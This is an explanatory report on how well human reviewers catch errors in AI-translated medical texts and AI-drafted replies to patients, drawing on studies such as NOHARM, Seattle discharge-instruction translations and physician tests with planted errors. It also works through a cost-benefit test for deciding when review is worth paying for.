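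The researchers compared these results with a hypothetical response that recommends nothing. That response had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. This matters for review because a patient waiting for a reviewer has no advice yet.

For a composite score, Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. They tried many combinations and chose one that kept the ranking of the models stable, so the top weight's closeness to MQM's 25 is a coincidence. The weights are good for comparing models, but they don't estimate how much worse a severe harm is for a patient.

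The 24.6% describes what could happen if a doctor treated the worst system's answer as complete and followed it exactly. It does not mean that a quarter of patients would come to severe harm. The grading was also strict, because an action that the answer implied but did not state often counted as an omission. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The cases were questions hard enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday questions from patients. But the share of omissions is large enough that strict grading probably does not explain all of it, and a reviewer who only looks for false statements will miss many errors that matter.

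*IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, grades the harm from what an answer leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about reducing the harm from a risky situation, GPT-5.2 scored the maximum of 4, while four of the five other models scored 1. One scenario proves little about a model, but the gap suggests that the difficulty of the question does not fully explain the most serious omissions.

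NOHARM also grades only medical harm to the patient. A needless scan may do little physical damage but still cost the patient hundreds of dollars. In a study of 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) adds psychological harm, economic harm and harm to the patient's autonomy, and uses a panel of language models as graders. A broader scale like this would be closer to what patients care about, though physicians will probably agree less about harm to autonomy than about harm from a dangerous drug.

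### Physicians who left out good AI advice

Wu and colleagues also tested whether AI helps physicians with the same cases. They recruited 101 board-certified American physicians in general fields such as family medicine, and each wrote plans for six patients. For two patients, the physicians could use the internet and reference works but no AI. For another two, they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for the remaining two they could use any tool. The researchers varied the order and graded the 606 plans against the specialists' lists.

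The physicians wrote modestly better plans when they could use AI, but still scored below the leading AI systems working alone. The chat records show that this was partly because they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had added every recommendation it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's, so the physicians evidently knew things that the model had missed.

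Some of the physicians may have left out routine advice because they would give it in person, or left out a test because they thought it was not worth the trouble, and the grading would count either as an omission. The study did not follow any patients, so nobody knows whether the fuller plans would have made anyone healthier. The physicians were also writing their own plans rather than checking an AI draft, and a draft might have made them keep more of the AI's recommendations, including bad ones. Still, the study is a warning against assuming that a qualified reviewer removes only errors, because a reviewer can also remove something the patient needed.

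### What both scales leave out

MQM and NOHARM grade an error by what it could do, not by how likely the recipient is to notice it. If a translated instruction reads "take the tablet through the window", the patient will probably notice the mistake and ask the pharmacist. If it reads "take two tablets" where the original had one, she will probably take two. An evaluator might call both errors critical, but the second is far more dangerous because, like an omission, it does not look wrong.

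The scales also have no separate grade for whether someone can undo the error. A physician may well rate an action as severe because it risks permanent injury, but the rating does not include how long people have to correct the mistake. A clinic that sends a patient the wrong appointment time can phone her the next morning, but that call would be too late if the clinic had told her to take a double dose that night. The UK AI Security Institute's study of personal advice did grade reversibility.

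The third omission is whether the reviewer has something to check the output against. A translation can be checked against its source text. TTT's *A Concrete Example* includes a French sentence about a resolution on reforming the European Union's electoral law, which the English version renders as "the reform of the laws of the European Union". Losing the word "electoral" changes the meaning a great deal, but the English sentence still reads perfectly well. A reviewer with only the English would have no reason to question it, while one who also has the French can compare the two word by word and find the missing word.

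W3C uses "editor" for someone who compares the whole translation with the source, and "reviewer", in its narrower sense, for someone who reads only the translation and judges whether it is right for its field. Only the second kind of check is possible for advice, because there is no original that contains the correct answer. A clinician checking an AI reply can use the patient's record, published guidelines and her own training to spot a false statement, such as a wrong maximum dose. These help much less with an omission, because she has to work out for herself what the reply should have contained.

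NOHARM shows how much work it takes to make omissions in medical advice visible. For just 100 cases, the researchers had to list thousands of possible actions and have 29 physicians rate them. A reviewer can check advice against these lists, roughly as one checks a translation against its source text, but a clinician with a queue of patients' messages has no such list.

Human reviewers can miss severe translation errors even when they have the source text. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which compares ways of evaluating machine translation, reports that human evaluators found 46.8% of the errors in a set of reference annotations and 65.3% of the severe ones. Some of the errors they missed may be disagreements about what counts as an error.

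### When review is worth its cost

Severity alone cannot settle whether a producer should have a person check an output. A terrible error may be so rare, or so hard for the reviewer to spot, that checking achieves little. A simple calculation combines four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the output contains a serious error.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of such errors that the reviewer notices and corrects.
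- *L* is the average loss if a serious error reaches the recipient.
- *c* is the cost of the review, including the reviewer's time and any harm from delay.

Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review, the reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the errors, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but the producer also pays *c*. Review is worth it if the total with review is lower:

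*p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c* < *p* × *L*

Subtracting the loss that remains from both sides leaves a short test:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the loss that review prevents. Two examples, a casual translation and a message to a patient about her medication, show how the test works. The figures in the first four rows are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| | Casual translation | Medication message |
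|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error, *p* | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Detection rate, *d* | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Loss from a serious error, *L* | $1 | $5,000 |
| Cost of review, *c* | $2 | $10 |
| Expected loss without review | $0.10 | $100 |
| Loss that review prevents | $0.09 | $30 |
| Loss that remains after review | $0.01 | $70 |

The translation is five times as likely to contain a serious error, and its reviewer is three times as likely to catch one, but review costs $2 and saves only 9 cents. The assumed detection rate of 0.9 is generous in light of *Beyond Prompts*, but even a perfect reviewer could save only 10 cents. Review can be worthwhile with more readers. If each reader of a faulty translation loses $1, review saves 9 cents per reader and the producer pays for it only once, so it saves more than it costs when there are at least 23 readers.

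For the medication message, review saves $30 and costs $10, so it is worth doing even though the reviewer misses seven errors in ten. She would need to catch only one in ten to break even. But $70 of the original $100 in expected loss remains. A clinic could truthfully say that a doctor reviews every message and that the review pays for itself, even though most of the expected harm would still reach its patients. Raising the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.5 would save another $20 per message.

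The detection rate of 0.3 is an assumption, and experiments with physicians are a better guide, but the rate could be that low if most severe errors are omissions. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors of commission and only 10% of errors of omission, and 80% of the severe errors are omissions. Her overall detection rate is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so she misses about three quarters of the severe errors even though she catches most false statements.

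This calculation can include factors that the severity scales leave out. *L* is smaller if the recipient is likely to notice an error before acting on it, or if someone can undo it afterwards, and *d* is usually higher if the reviewer has a source text. The scales don't give a value for *L*. If a minor error in a translation costs a reader 10 cents' worth of annoyance, a critical error would cost $2.50 by MQM's weights, which is far too low for a mistake that could put someone in hospital. NOHARM's rates can't be used directly as *p* either, because they count errors with the potential for severe harm in difficult cases, and many such errors would harm nobody.

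The test also assumes that the reviewer only improves the output. If she sometimes removes good advice or adds a mistake, the producer should subtract that loss from the left side. The physicians' omission of GPT-5.4's useful recommendations suggests that this loss is not always small.

The loss is probably the least reliable number in the medication example. If a serious error costs $5,000 on average, review is worth its cost as long as at least one message in 150 contains such an error. If the average is $500,000, which is plausible if some patients suffer permanent injury, review is worth its cost even when only one message in 15,000 does. A producer that underestimates the loss could therefore stop reviewing much too early as its AI system improves. For the test to be fair, *L* has to include everyone's losses, above all the patient's, whether or not anyone could sue for them.

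### Harms that should not have a price

Many people will object to putting a dollar figure on a patient's death or disability. Some of the objection is practical, because nobody knows the right figure and a precise-looking calculation can hide a guess. The moral objection is to trading a patient's safety against other people's money, and it is harder to answer because better estimates would not help. If a patient dies because a clinic saved $10 on a review, the clinic has not treated her fairly just because its sums were correct.

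A producer that accepts this objection can require a qualified person to always review certain outputs, such as any message that tells a patient to start, stop or change a drug, and still use the test for everything else. Translation buyers already combine a fixed rule with a calculation when they add up penalty points but fail any text with a critical error. Anthropic's policy also works like a fixed rule for the recommendations on its list, since it has no exception for cases in which review would cost more than it saves.

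Fixed rules do not remove the trade-off. Clinicians' time is limited, and if a clinic's rule covers too many messages, they will read each one faster and miss more. Someone also has to decide which harms go on the list, which is hard to do without considering how likely they are. But a short list of grave harms is a good safeguard against a wrong estimate of *L*. The calculation remains useful even for messages the rule covers. The rule guarantees that a doctor looks at the message about the antidepressant, and the $70 in the example is a reason to ask how well she can check it.

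## Review of machine translation

Translation buyers have long paid for more checking when more depends on the text. But a reviewer has to read both languages, and many people who now translate with AI read only one.

### One manual, three uses

How much review a machine translation needs depends on how it will be used. If an AI system translates the Finnish manual for a hay rake into English, a collector of old farm machinery who reads it out of curiosity needs no reviewer. A dealer deciding whether to stock the rake may want someone to tidy the translation until his staff can follow it. The manufacturer needs a much more careful check before it ships the English manual with the machine. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026), a study of farm machinery manuals, gives the example of an instruction to switch off the shaft drive that is mistranslated as an instruction to switch it on. That mistake would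 not harm the collector, but a farmer clearing a blockage could lose a hand.

Translators call the correction of machine output post-editing. The international standard (ISO, 2017) defines full post-editing as work "to obtain a product comparable to a product obtained by human translation". Light post-editing aims only for "a merely comprehensible text". The choice depends on the purpose of the translation. People usually read casual text unreviewed, while companies usually order light post-editing for internal documents and full post-editing for publication. For example, *What is the difference between light and full post editing*, by the content agency greatcontent, recommends light post-editing for text that is urgent or for internal use.

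These levels describe how polished a text should be, which only roughly corresponds to how dangerous an error would be. "Tighten the bolts to 850 newton metres" is easy to understand, but following it could be ruinous if the original says 85. ISO includes checking accuracy in all post-editing, so a good light post-editor would compare the figure with the source. But a buyer who orders a merely comprehensible text may not have paid for that comparison. Internal documents can also be riskier than published ones. An error in a factory's internal procedure for shutting down a press could injure someone, while an error in a brochure sent to thousands of customers is unlikely to.

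A revision of the standard may narrow this gap. Crossley reports in *ISO 18587* that the revision keeps both levels but puts more weight on customer requirements and risk assessment. The draft published by the German standards body DIN (2026) also has an annex of questions for deciding whether a text suits machine translation and post-editing. The draft was open for public comment until 11 November 2026, so the 2017 edition still applies.

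Another international standard already recommends that translators who know both languages and the product review every translation of a manual. Oksanen points out that a manual in 20 languages may then need 20 reviewers, which manufacturers rarely have.

### Discharge instructions in four languages

Hospitals give patients written instructions when they go home, covering topics such as medicines, follow-up visits and symptoms that mean they should return. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) compared AI and professional translations of 34 real instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words and obtained a professional and an AI translation of each section into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese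 and Somali.

Other professional translators then graded both versions without knowing which was which. The same person graded both versions of any given instruction, so a strict grader could not drag down only one method. The graders scored fluency, completeness and meaning, and they rated the effect of errors on care from 1 to 5. The researchers illustrate the grades with examples:

- 1 (harms the patient): a nasogastric tube, used for feeding, becomes a "test tube".
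- 2 (impairs care): "changes in sensation" after surgery become "changes in poetry".
- 3 (delays care): one of the symptoms that should prompt a call to the cardiologist is unintelligible.
- 4 (unclear effect): "lethargy" becomes "excessive sleeping".
- 5 (no effect): the words "on-call" are missing from the description of a doctor.

Martos and colleagues counted grades 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. Pediatricians decided when a translator could not judge the effect. This scale concerns only the patient's care, unlike MQM's critical grade.

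| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with at least one: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Patients take home a whole instruction rather than a section, so the last two columns are closer to what families would experience. In those columns, the Spanish figures are 8 and 4 out of 34 instructions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' figures are also surprisingly high. More than half of their Chinese instructions contained an error that the graders thought could at least delay care, so using a qualified human translator does not guarantee a safe text. Strict grading may explain some of these high figures.

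The study compared professional translations with AI translations that nobody had post-edited, so it doesn't show how many of the errors a reviewer would have removed. It does suggest that the reviewer's job would differ by language. A Somali reviewer would have to repair nearly every section and might finish sooner by translating the English from scratch. A Spanish reviewer would be looking for ten bad sections among 148, and might well stop reading closely after the first few dozen good ones.

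The AI in this study was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, which was built only for translation. The instructions dated from May 2023 to May 2024. The hospital had also tried a large language model on two instructions per language, but its language staff preferred the translator's output, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would invent content.

### How language models have done

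Two smaller studies tested language models on the same kind of text. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate 100 instructions that a Boston emergency department had issued in the second half of 2024. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two medical interpreters gave the translations average scores between 4.8 and 5 out of 5. Only one translation received a 3, from a reviewer who objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", but the term was judged acceptable on a second review.

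Such scores are hard to interpret without human translations graded alongside them. The Seattle graders found clinically impactful errors in 7% of the sections that professionals had translated into Spanish, while the Boston evaluators found none in 100 complete instructions that Claude had translated. Claude may have translated better than the Seattle professionals, or the Boston evaluators may have graded more generously.

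Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Each tool translated four short instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and one professional translator per language graded the results without knowing which tool produced them. The translators found potentially harmful errors by Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian and Portuguese, some of them in abbreviations, but none by ChatGPT-4.

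That result is encouraging, but ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations. A tool that made a harmful error in one of every five translations would still have about a 7% chance of producing 12 without one. The Vietnamese results also show how much the findings depend on the graders and the texts. The translator in this study found no potentially harmful Vietnamese translations by any of the three tools, while the Seattle graders found clinically impactful errors in 41% of Azure's Vietnamese sections.

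Models have improved greatly since 2024, so current ones would probably make fewer errors, perhaps far fewer in Somali. A hospital would still have to test its own system in each language it uses, because good results in Spanish did not predict the results in Somali.

### When US law requires a translator

US health organisations do not have a free choice about review. A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), applies to those that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. Under the text in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

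- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of someone with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The first two triggers concern the stakes. The third concerns the chance of an error, since technical language is harder to translate, and it applies even when a mistake would do little damage. In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026), the law firm Sheppard Mullin expects many healthcare documents to meet at least one of the three. Discharge instructions clearly do, while a notice of cafeteria hours probably does not.

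*Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a non-binding guidance letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, explains how the federal health department reads the rule. A qualified translator must have demonstrated that she can write both languages and translate accurately, including any specialised vocabulary, so a hospital cannot simply ask a nurse who says she is fluent in Somali. The rule does not say when the review must happen, but the letter allows staff to use a translation before it is reviewed only in emergencies, such as when a paramedic has no other way to talk to a patient. The review must then happen as soon as practicable. When none of the rule's triggers for review applies, the letter says that staff should warn the patient that the translation may contain errors.

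The Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule, and patients can complain to it. When the office's director judges whether an organisation has given people meaningful access, she or he must give substantial weight to how important the communication was to the patient, and must also consider how well the organisation's written procedures work. The rule does not require a hospital to record who reviewed a translation or what they changed. Complaints are a weak substitute for such records, because a patient who reads only Somali cannot easily discover that her instructions differ from the English.

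The requirement was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. Courts have blocked parts of the 2024 regulation that contains it, but Sheppard Mullin described the translation requirement as current law in May 2026. The health department had considered a stricter rule that a translator check every machine translation, but declined to adopt it. California may go further. A bill before the state Senate in May would exclude AI without human review from the legal definition of a qualified translator.

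The federal rule requires the same review for Spanish, where Azure matched professionals on harmful errors, as for Somali. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation commonly takes several days, and 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases, while a patient may be leaving within the hour. According to Carreras Tartak and colleagues, most patients who prefer another language still receive their instructions in English. An unreviewed Spanish translation could easily be safer than English instructions for a patient who prefers Spanish. But hospitals can't legally avoid the review by providing only English, because the same section of the code requires them to take reasonable steps to give patients meaningful access. For Spanish, having a translator correct a good AI draft is a sensible compromise if it cuts the wait to minutes. The Seattle evidence suggests that a Somali draft would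 save little time.

### Software that looks for critical errors

Where translators are scarce, software could point them to the sentences most likely to do harm. In critical error detection, a model receives a sentence and its translation, without a correct version for comparison, and flags the translation if it changes the meaning in a way that matters. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested this on English sentences translated into German. Its detailed instructions told models to flag five kinds of error: toxic language added or lost in translation, a change in a health or safety warning, a wrong name, a reversed negation or sentiment, and a wrong number, date or unit.

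The researchers measured accuracy on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the correct labels and 0 is no better than guessing. On a set of subtle errors from 2021, GPT-4o scored 0.33 with a brief instruction. The best system, a smaller version of GPT-4o they had trained on about 170,000 examples, scored 0.51. On a newer set containing errors that its makers had planted and checked by hand, GPT-4o scored 0.95 with the same brief instruction. The kind of test evidently affects the score more than the choice of model does, and a hospital cannot know in advance which score would be closer to the one it would get on its own documents. In the detailed instructions, the researchers also told the models to pass a translation when in doubt, but a hospital would usually want doubtful translations held back.

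Finding the exact place of an error is harder than flagging a sentence. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared the errors marked by four language models with those marked by human evaluators. Omissions were hard for both to find. On a scale from 0 to 1, humans' agreement with one another on omissions was only 0.36. The best model's agreement with them was 0.30, and the other three models scored between 0.06 and 0.15.

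### Why a lost "not" is hard to catch

A sentence in Oksanen's farm manuals warns that the tractor's electrical supply "must not be connected" while someone fits the lights. Without the negation, the Finnish means that the supply may be connected. The sentence is still grammatical and sounds like the rest of the manual, so a person reading only the Finnish has no reason to suspect an error. A program that scores the overall similarity of two sentences may also lower its score only slightly, because nearly all the words are the same.

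Oksanen planted 5,332 errors of this sort in manuals in 24 languages and tried two ways of catching them with a small language model. In the first, the model translated the text back into English so an English reader could compare it with the original. In the second, the model compared the English and the translation directly and reported any difference. Oksanen tested the model before and after training it on the manufacturer's other manuals.

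| Planted error | Still visible in back-translation, untrained model | Still visible in back-translation, trained model | Caught by trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, such as 30 hours changed to 300 | 97% | 93% | 85% |
| Unit | 100% | 88% | 62% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| Removed negation | 85% | 66% | 98% |

Training made back-translation worse at exposing translation errors. The model was trained on so many manuals that used "must" in English that it wrote "must" even where the translation meant "should". An English reader would then have seen a flawless sentence and approved a faulty translation. Standard quality scores for the back-translations rose at the same time, so a manufacturer relying on them would have thought the check had improved.

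After training, the checker caught 98% of negation errors, up from 28%. It still had gaps, and never noticed when "Nm", the unit for tightening a bolt, became "N". The planted errors were also easier than real text in one respect, because each was the only change in an otherwise faithful translation, while human translators constantly rephrase. Oksanen examined 20 of the checker's alerts on real Finnish translations and found that 19 were false. In nine, the checker reported a missing negation where the Finnish expressed the same restriction in positive words. In the other ten, it mistook a normal Finnish way of saying "must" for "should".

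### What a producer can check in an unfamiliar language

A clinic worker who reads only English can still check parts of a Somali translation. She can compare the doses, dates and telephone numbers with the original, look for the drug names, and count the items in a list. A simple program can do part of this too. Oksanen's program caught every planted change to a number or unit, but it also flagged 38% of harmless changes, such as a different way of writing thousands.

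A physician who can't read a translation can have it translated back into English. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether to give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from discharge instructions. Some saw a back-translation and others an automatic quality rating. Of those with a back-translation, 94% rightly withheld a faulty translation about how often to take two antibiotics, compared with 53% of those with a rating. But only 31% of the back-translation group made the right decision on a sentence telling patients to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin. Back-translation did not improve the physicians' decisions overall, after weighting for their confidence. It helped most with the dangerous errors, while the ratings helped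 more with recognising good translations.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested four aids with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Participants judged whether 20 translated sentences about COVID-19 were safe to share with a neighbour, and half were not. They were right 65% of the time with highlights on suspected errors in the Spanish, 69% with a written explanation by a language model, 72% with a back-translation, and 77% with a table of questions about the content. The table gave one answer to each question from the English original and another from the back-translation, so a mismatch showed participants something specific to check. Participants abandoned a correct decision in 13% of cases with the language model's explanations, compared with 7% with back-translation.

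Even with the best aid, participants got almost a quarter of the decisions wrong, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing. They were also generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones, although recognising bad ones matters more for safety. These experiments used older systems, and better aids may improve the results. A back-translation from a general system is probably worth the minute it takes, as long as nobody treats an error-free result as proof that the translation is correct.

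If the software flags a missing "not", the clinic worker can hold the translation back, or simplify the English and try again, but only someone who reads both languages can tell her whether the warning is right.

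## Review of health advice

When researchers planted serious errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, physicians missed about two thirds of them, even though they could read every word of the drafts.

### From draft to sent message

UC San Diego Health was one of the first American health systems to build AI-drafted replies to patients into its records software. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software worked in 2023. It drafted replies to four types of message: refill requests, questions about test results, paperwork and general questions. A draft usually appeared within a minute. If it took more than four minutes, the physician saw the message without one.

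The physician opens her inbox and sees the woman's message with the draft. She can click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". If she starts with the draft, she can change or delete any of it before sending. The software adds her name at the end and, by default, a line telling the patient that part of the message was generated automatically and that the physician "reviewed and edited" it. The software inserts this line before she has checked anything, so if she sends the draft unchanged, the patient will still read that she edited it unless she removes the line.

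Tai-Seale and colleagues give examples of what a careful physician changes in an AI-drafted reply. For a patient with a sore elbow, the draft suggested that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept only the opening sentence. She wrote that x-rays were unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and that she would rather examine the elbow first. Another patient's pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose of a drug in stock, and the draft included an offer to write a new prescription for it. The physician kept the pleasantries but replaced the offer with a warning that the dose was fairly high and a question about side effects.

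### Errors that physicians missed

Biro, Handley and colleagues tested how reliably physicians make such corrections in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, edit them as needed and "send" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

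- The name of a drug had a typo.
- The guidance on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The reply did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The reply treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug, although they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

In each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed the problem in the reply that would have led a parent to treat a child's emergency with fluids and rest. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unchanged.

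Those figures also show that an edit is poor evidence of a good review. At least 65% of the physicians left each error in place, but no more than 45% sent the draft unedited. So at least one in five edited each faulty draft and still missed the error. A clinic that judged attention by counting edits would have classed those physicians as careful.

After the exercise, 75% of the physicians said the drafts were safe to use and 90% said they trusted them. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less attentive because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a better AI system could make each remaining error harder to catch, because a clinician who has read 200 good drafts has little reason to expect a bad one.

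The experiment was small, so when seven of 20 physicians catch an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. Four errors are also too few to represent all the errors a reply can contain. In practice, physicians might check a message about a child they had treated more carefully than they did in the experiment, or the last message of a long evening less carefully. But their average detection rate, about a third, is close to the 0.3 assumed earlier for the medication message. Even if physicians caught 57% of errors, more than four in ten would still reach the patient.

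It is less clear how often real drafts contain errors this serious. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies. In one, radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models probably do better, and most patients' questions involve less risk than a cancer patient's.

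### What checking costs

Hospitals bought these systems largely to save clinicians time. Tai-Seale and colleagues studied 52 physicians who volunteered to receive drafts, and randomly chose some to start three weeks later than the rest. Another 70 physicians received no drafts and served as a comparison. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts raised reading time by 21.8% and made the replies 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

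Longer reading is good for patients if the physicians spent the extra time checking the draft. But in the first group, the median reading time rose only from 26 seconds to 31, and those 31 seconds had to cover both the patient's message and the draft. Physicians probably did some checking after they clicked "Start with Draft", but the study counted that time as writing, and its median was about a minute. A total of a minute and a half is enough to fix a clumsy sentence but leaves little time to open the patient's record and work out what the draft should have said.

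In several other early American trials that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians used only 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one of these trials, clinicians spent as much time as before but reported less exhaustion. Staff at a large New York health system used 19.4% of drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. Clinicians used the drafts more often at a hospital that works in a language other than English, starting from the draft 58% of the time, according to Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025). They wrote faster when they kept most of the draft, but longer reading cancelled out the gain.

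A draft that a clinician discards cannot hurt the patient, so low use gives some protection, though it is wasteful. Biro and colleagues required all their physicians to work from drafts, so their results apply best to the minority of replies that clinicians choose to base on a draft.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much of a draft reply to a patient a clinician would have to change. The Dartmouth researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system, used nearly all of them to train models, and tested drafts on 700 other examples, some partly synthetic. A language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and counted what the clinician would need to add and delete. The researchers did not measure editing time or send any drafts to patients.

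The best commercial model tested was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, 20% of its draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft contained 43% of what the clinician had wanted to say. The clinician would therefore have to delete four fifths of the draft and still write more than half of the reply. The researchers combine the two shares into a single score, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

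In a second comparison, the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, and the reduction was 24%. Clinicians evidently disagree a great deal about what to write, so a draft can differ from a physician's own reply without being wrong. The first result therefore can't be read simply as a judgment of AI.

The results on the drafts' content are more worrying. The table gives the share of replies with each kind of content. The AI columns are averages for three small models, before and after the researchers trained them on what good replies include.

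| Content of the reply | Clinicians | AI without special training | AI after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Clinicians often asked for more information where the untrained models went straight to an assessment and a plan. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI wrote that the drug might require some adjustment in her diet. Nothing in its draft was obviously false, but a physician replaced this statement with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

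According to Dartmouth's article, physicians may spend more time editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. This is plausible but still a projection, since the researchers measured edits, not time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the researchers, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when the physician edits less than 30% of the content. That target conflicts with careful review, because a physician saves the most time when she accepts a draft nearly whole, which is also when she is most likely to pass on a mistake she would never have made herself.

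### Moving the physician to the end of the interview

Google's researchers have tried giving the AI more of the work and the physician a more formal role. Their system, g-AMIE, is a version of the company's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with added restrictions. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it handles a case:

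1. One AI agent interviews the patient by text. It asks about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines, then asks further questions to choose between possible diagnoses. At the end it summarises what it has heard and invites corrections.
2. A second agent screens every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation fitted to that patient, the agent rewrites it, with up to three attempts.
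3. A third agent writes a structured note with four parts: what the patient reports, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician opens the case on a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the message side by side. She can edit the note and the message. She then either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

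The patient gets no diagnosis or treatment advice until a physician has approved it. The physician can review the case after the interview, so they don't have to be available during it.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor repeated the case with an early-career physician and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. These clinicians, like the system, had to hold back their advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians graded the results.

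The second agent mostly kept individual advice out of g-AMIE's interviews. Graders found none in 90% of the interviews, and no interview that definitely contained any. The system's questions covered 64% of the warning signs on a checklist, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. The reviewing physicians authorised the system's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases.

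The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The edits also tended to worsen its choice of tests, though they improved its advice on follow-up. In 43.3% of cases, graders thought the physicians had not edited the patient's message appropriately.

The physicians were much better at correcting details that the AI had made up. This fits the comparison with translation, since a physician can check the note against the transcript as she would check a translation against its source text. She can find symptoms in the note that the patient never mentioned, and symptoms that the note left out. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. However, she can't determine from the transcript which diagnosis is right.

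The edits may have produced poor results for other reasons. The system's first choice of diagnosis was already correct in 81.7% of cases, which left more room to make it worse than to improve it. The graders may have disagreed with the reviewers, who had no special training for the task and were not told what kind of clinic to assume. And 60 cases are too few to capture the rare disaster that a physician might prevent. The results don't make a strong case for removing reviewers, but they are a good reason to train them and tell them which parts of a note most need their attention.

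Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The saving is useful, though it comes from comparing two separate experiments. It could have been larger, but g-AMIE wrote long notes that physicians spent time cutting down. In interviews, the reviewers described the work as mentally demanding (Stutz and Harris, 2025, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*). A clinic that used the saved time to give each physician more cases might get lower-quality reviews.

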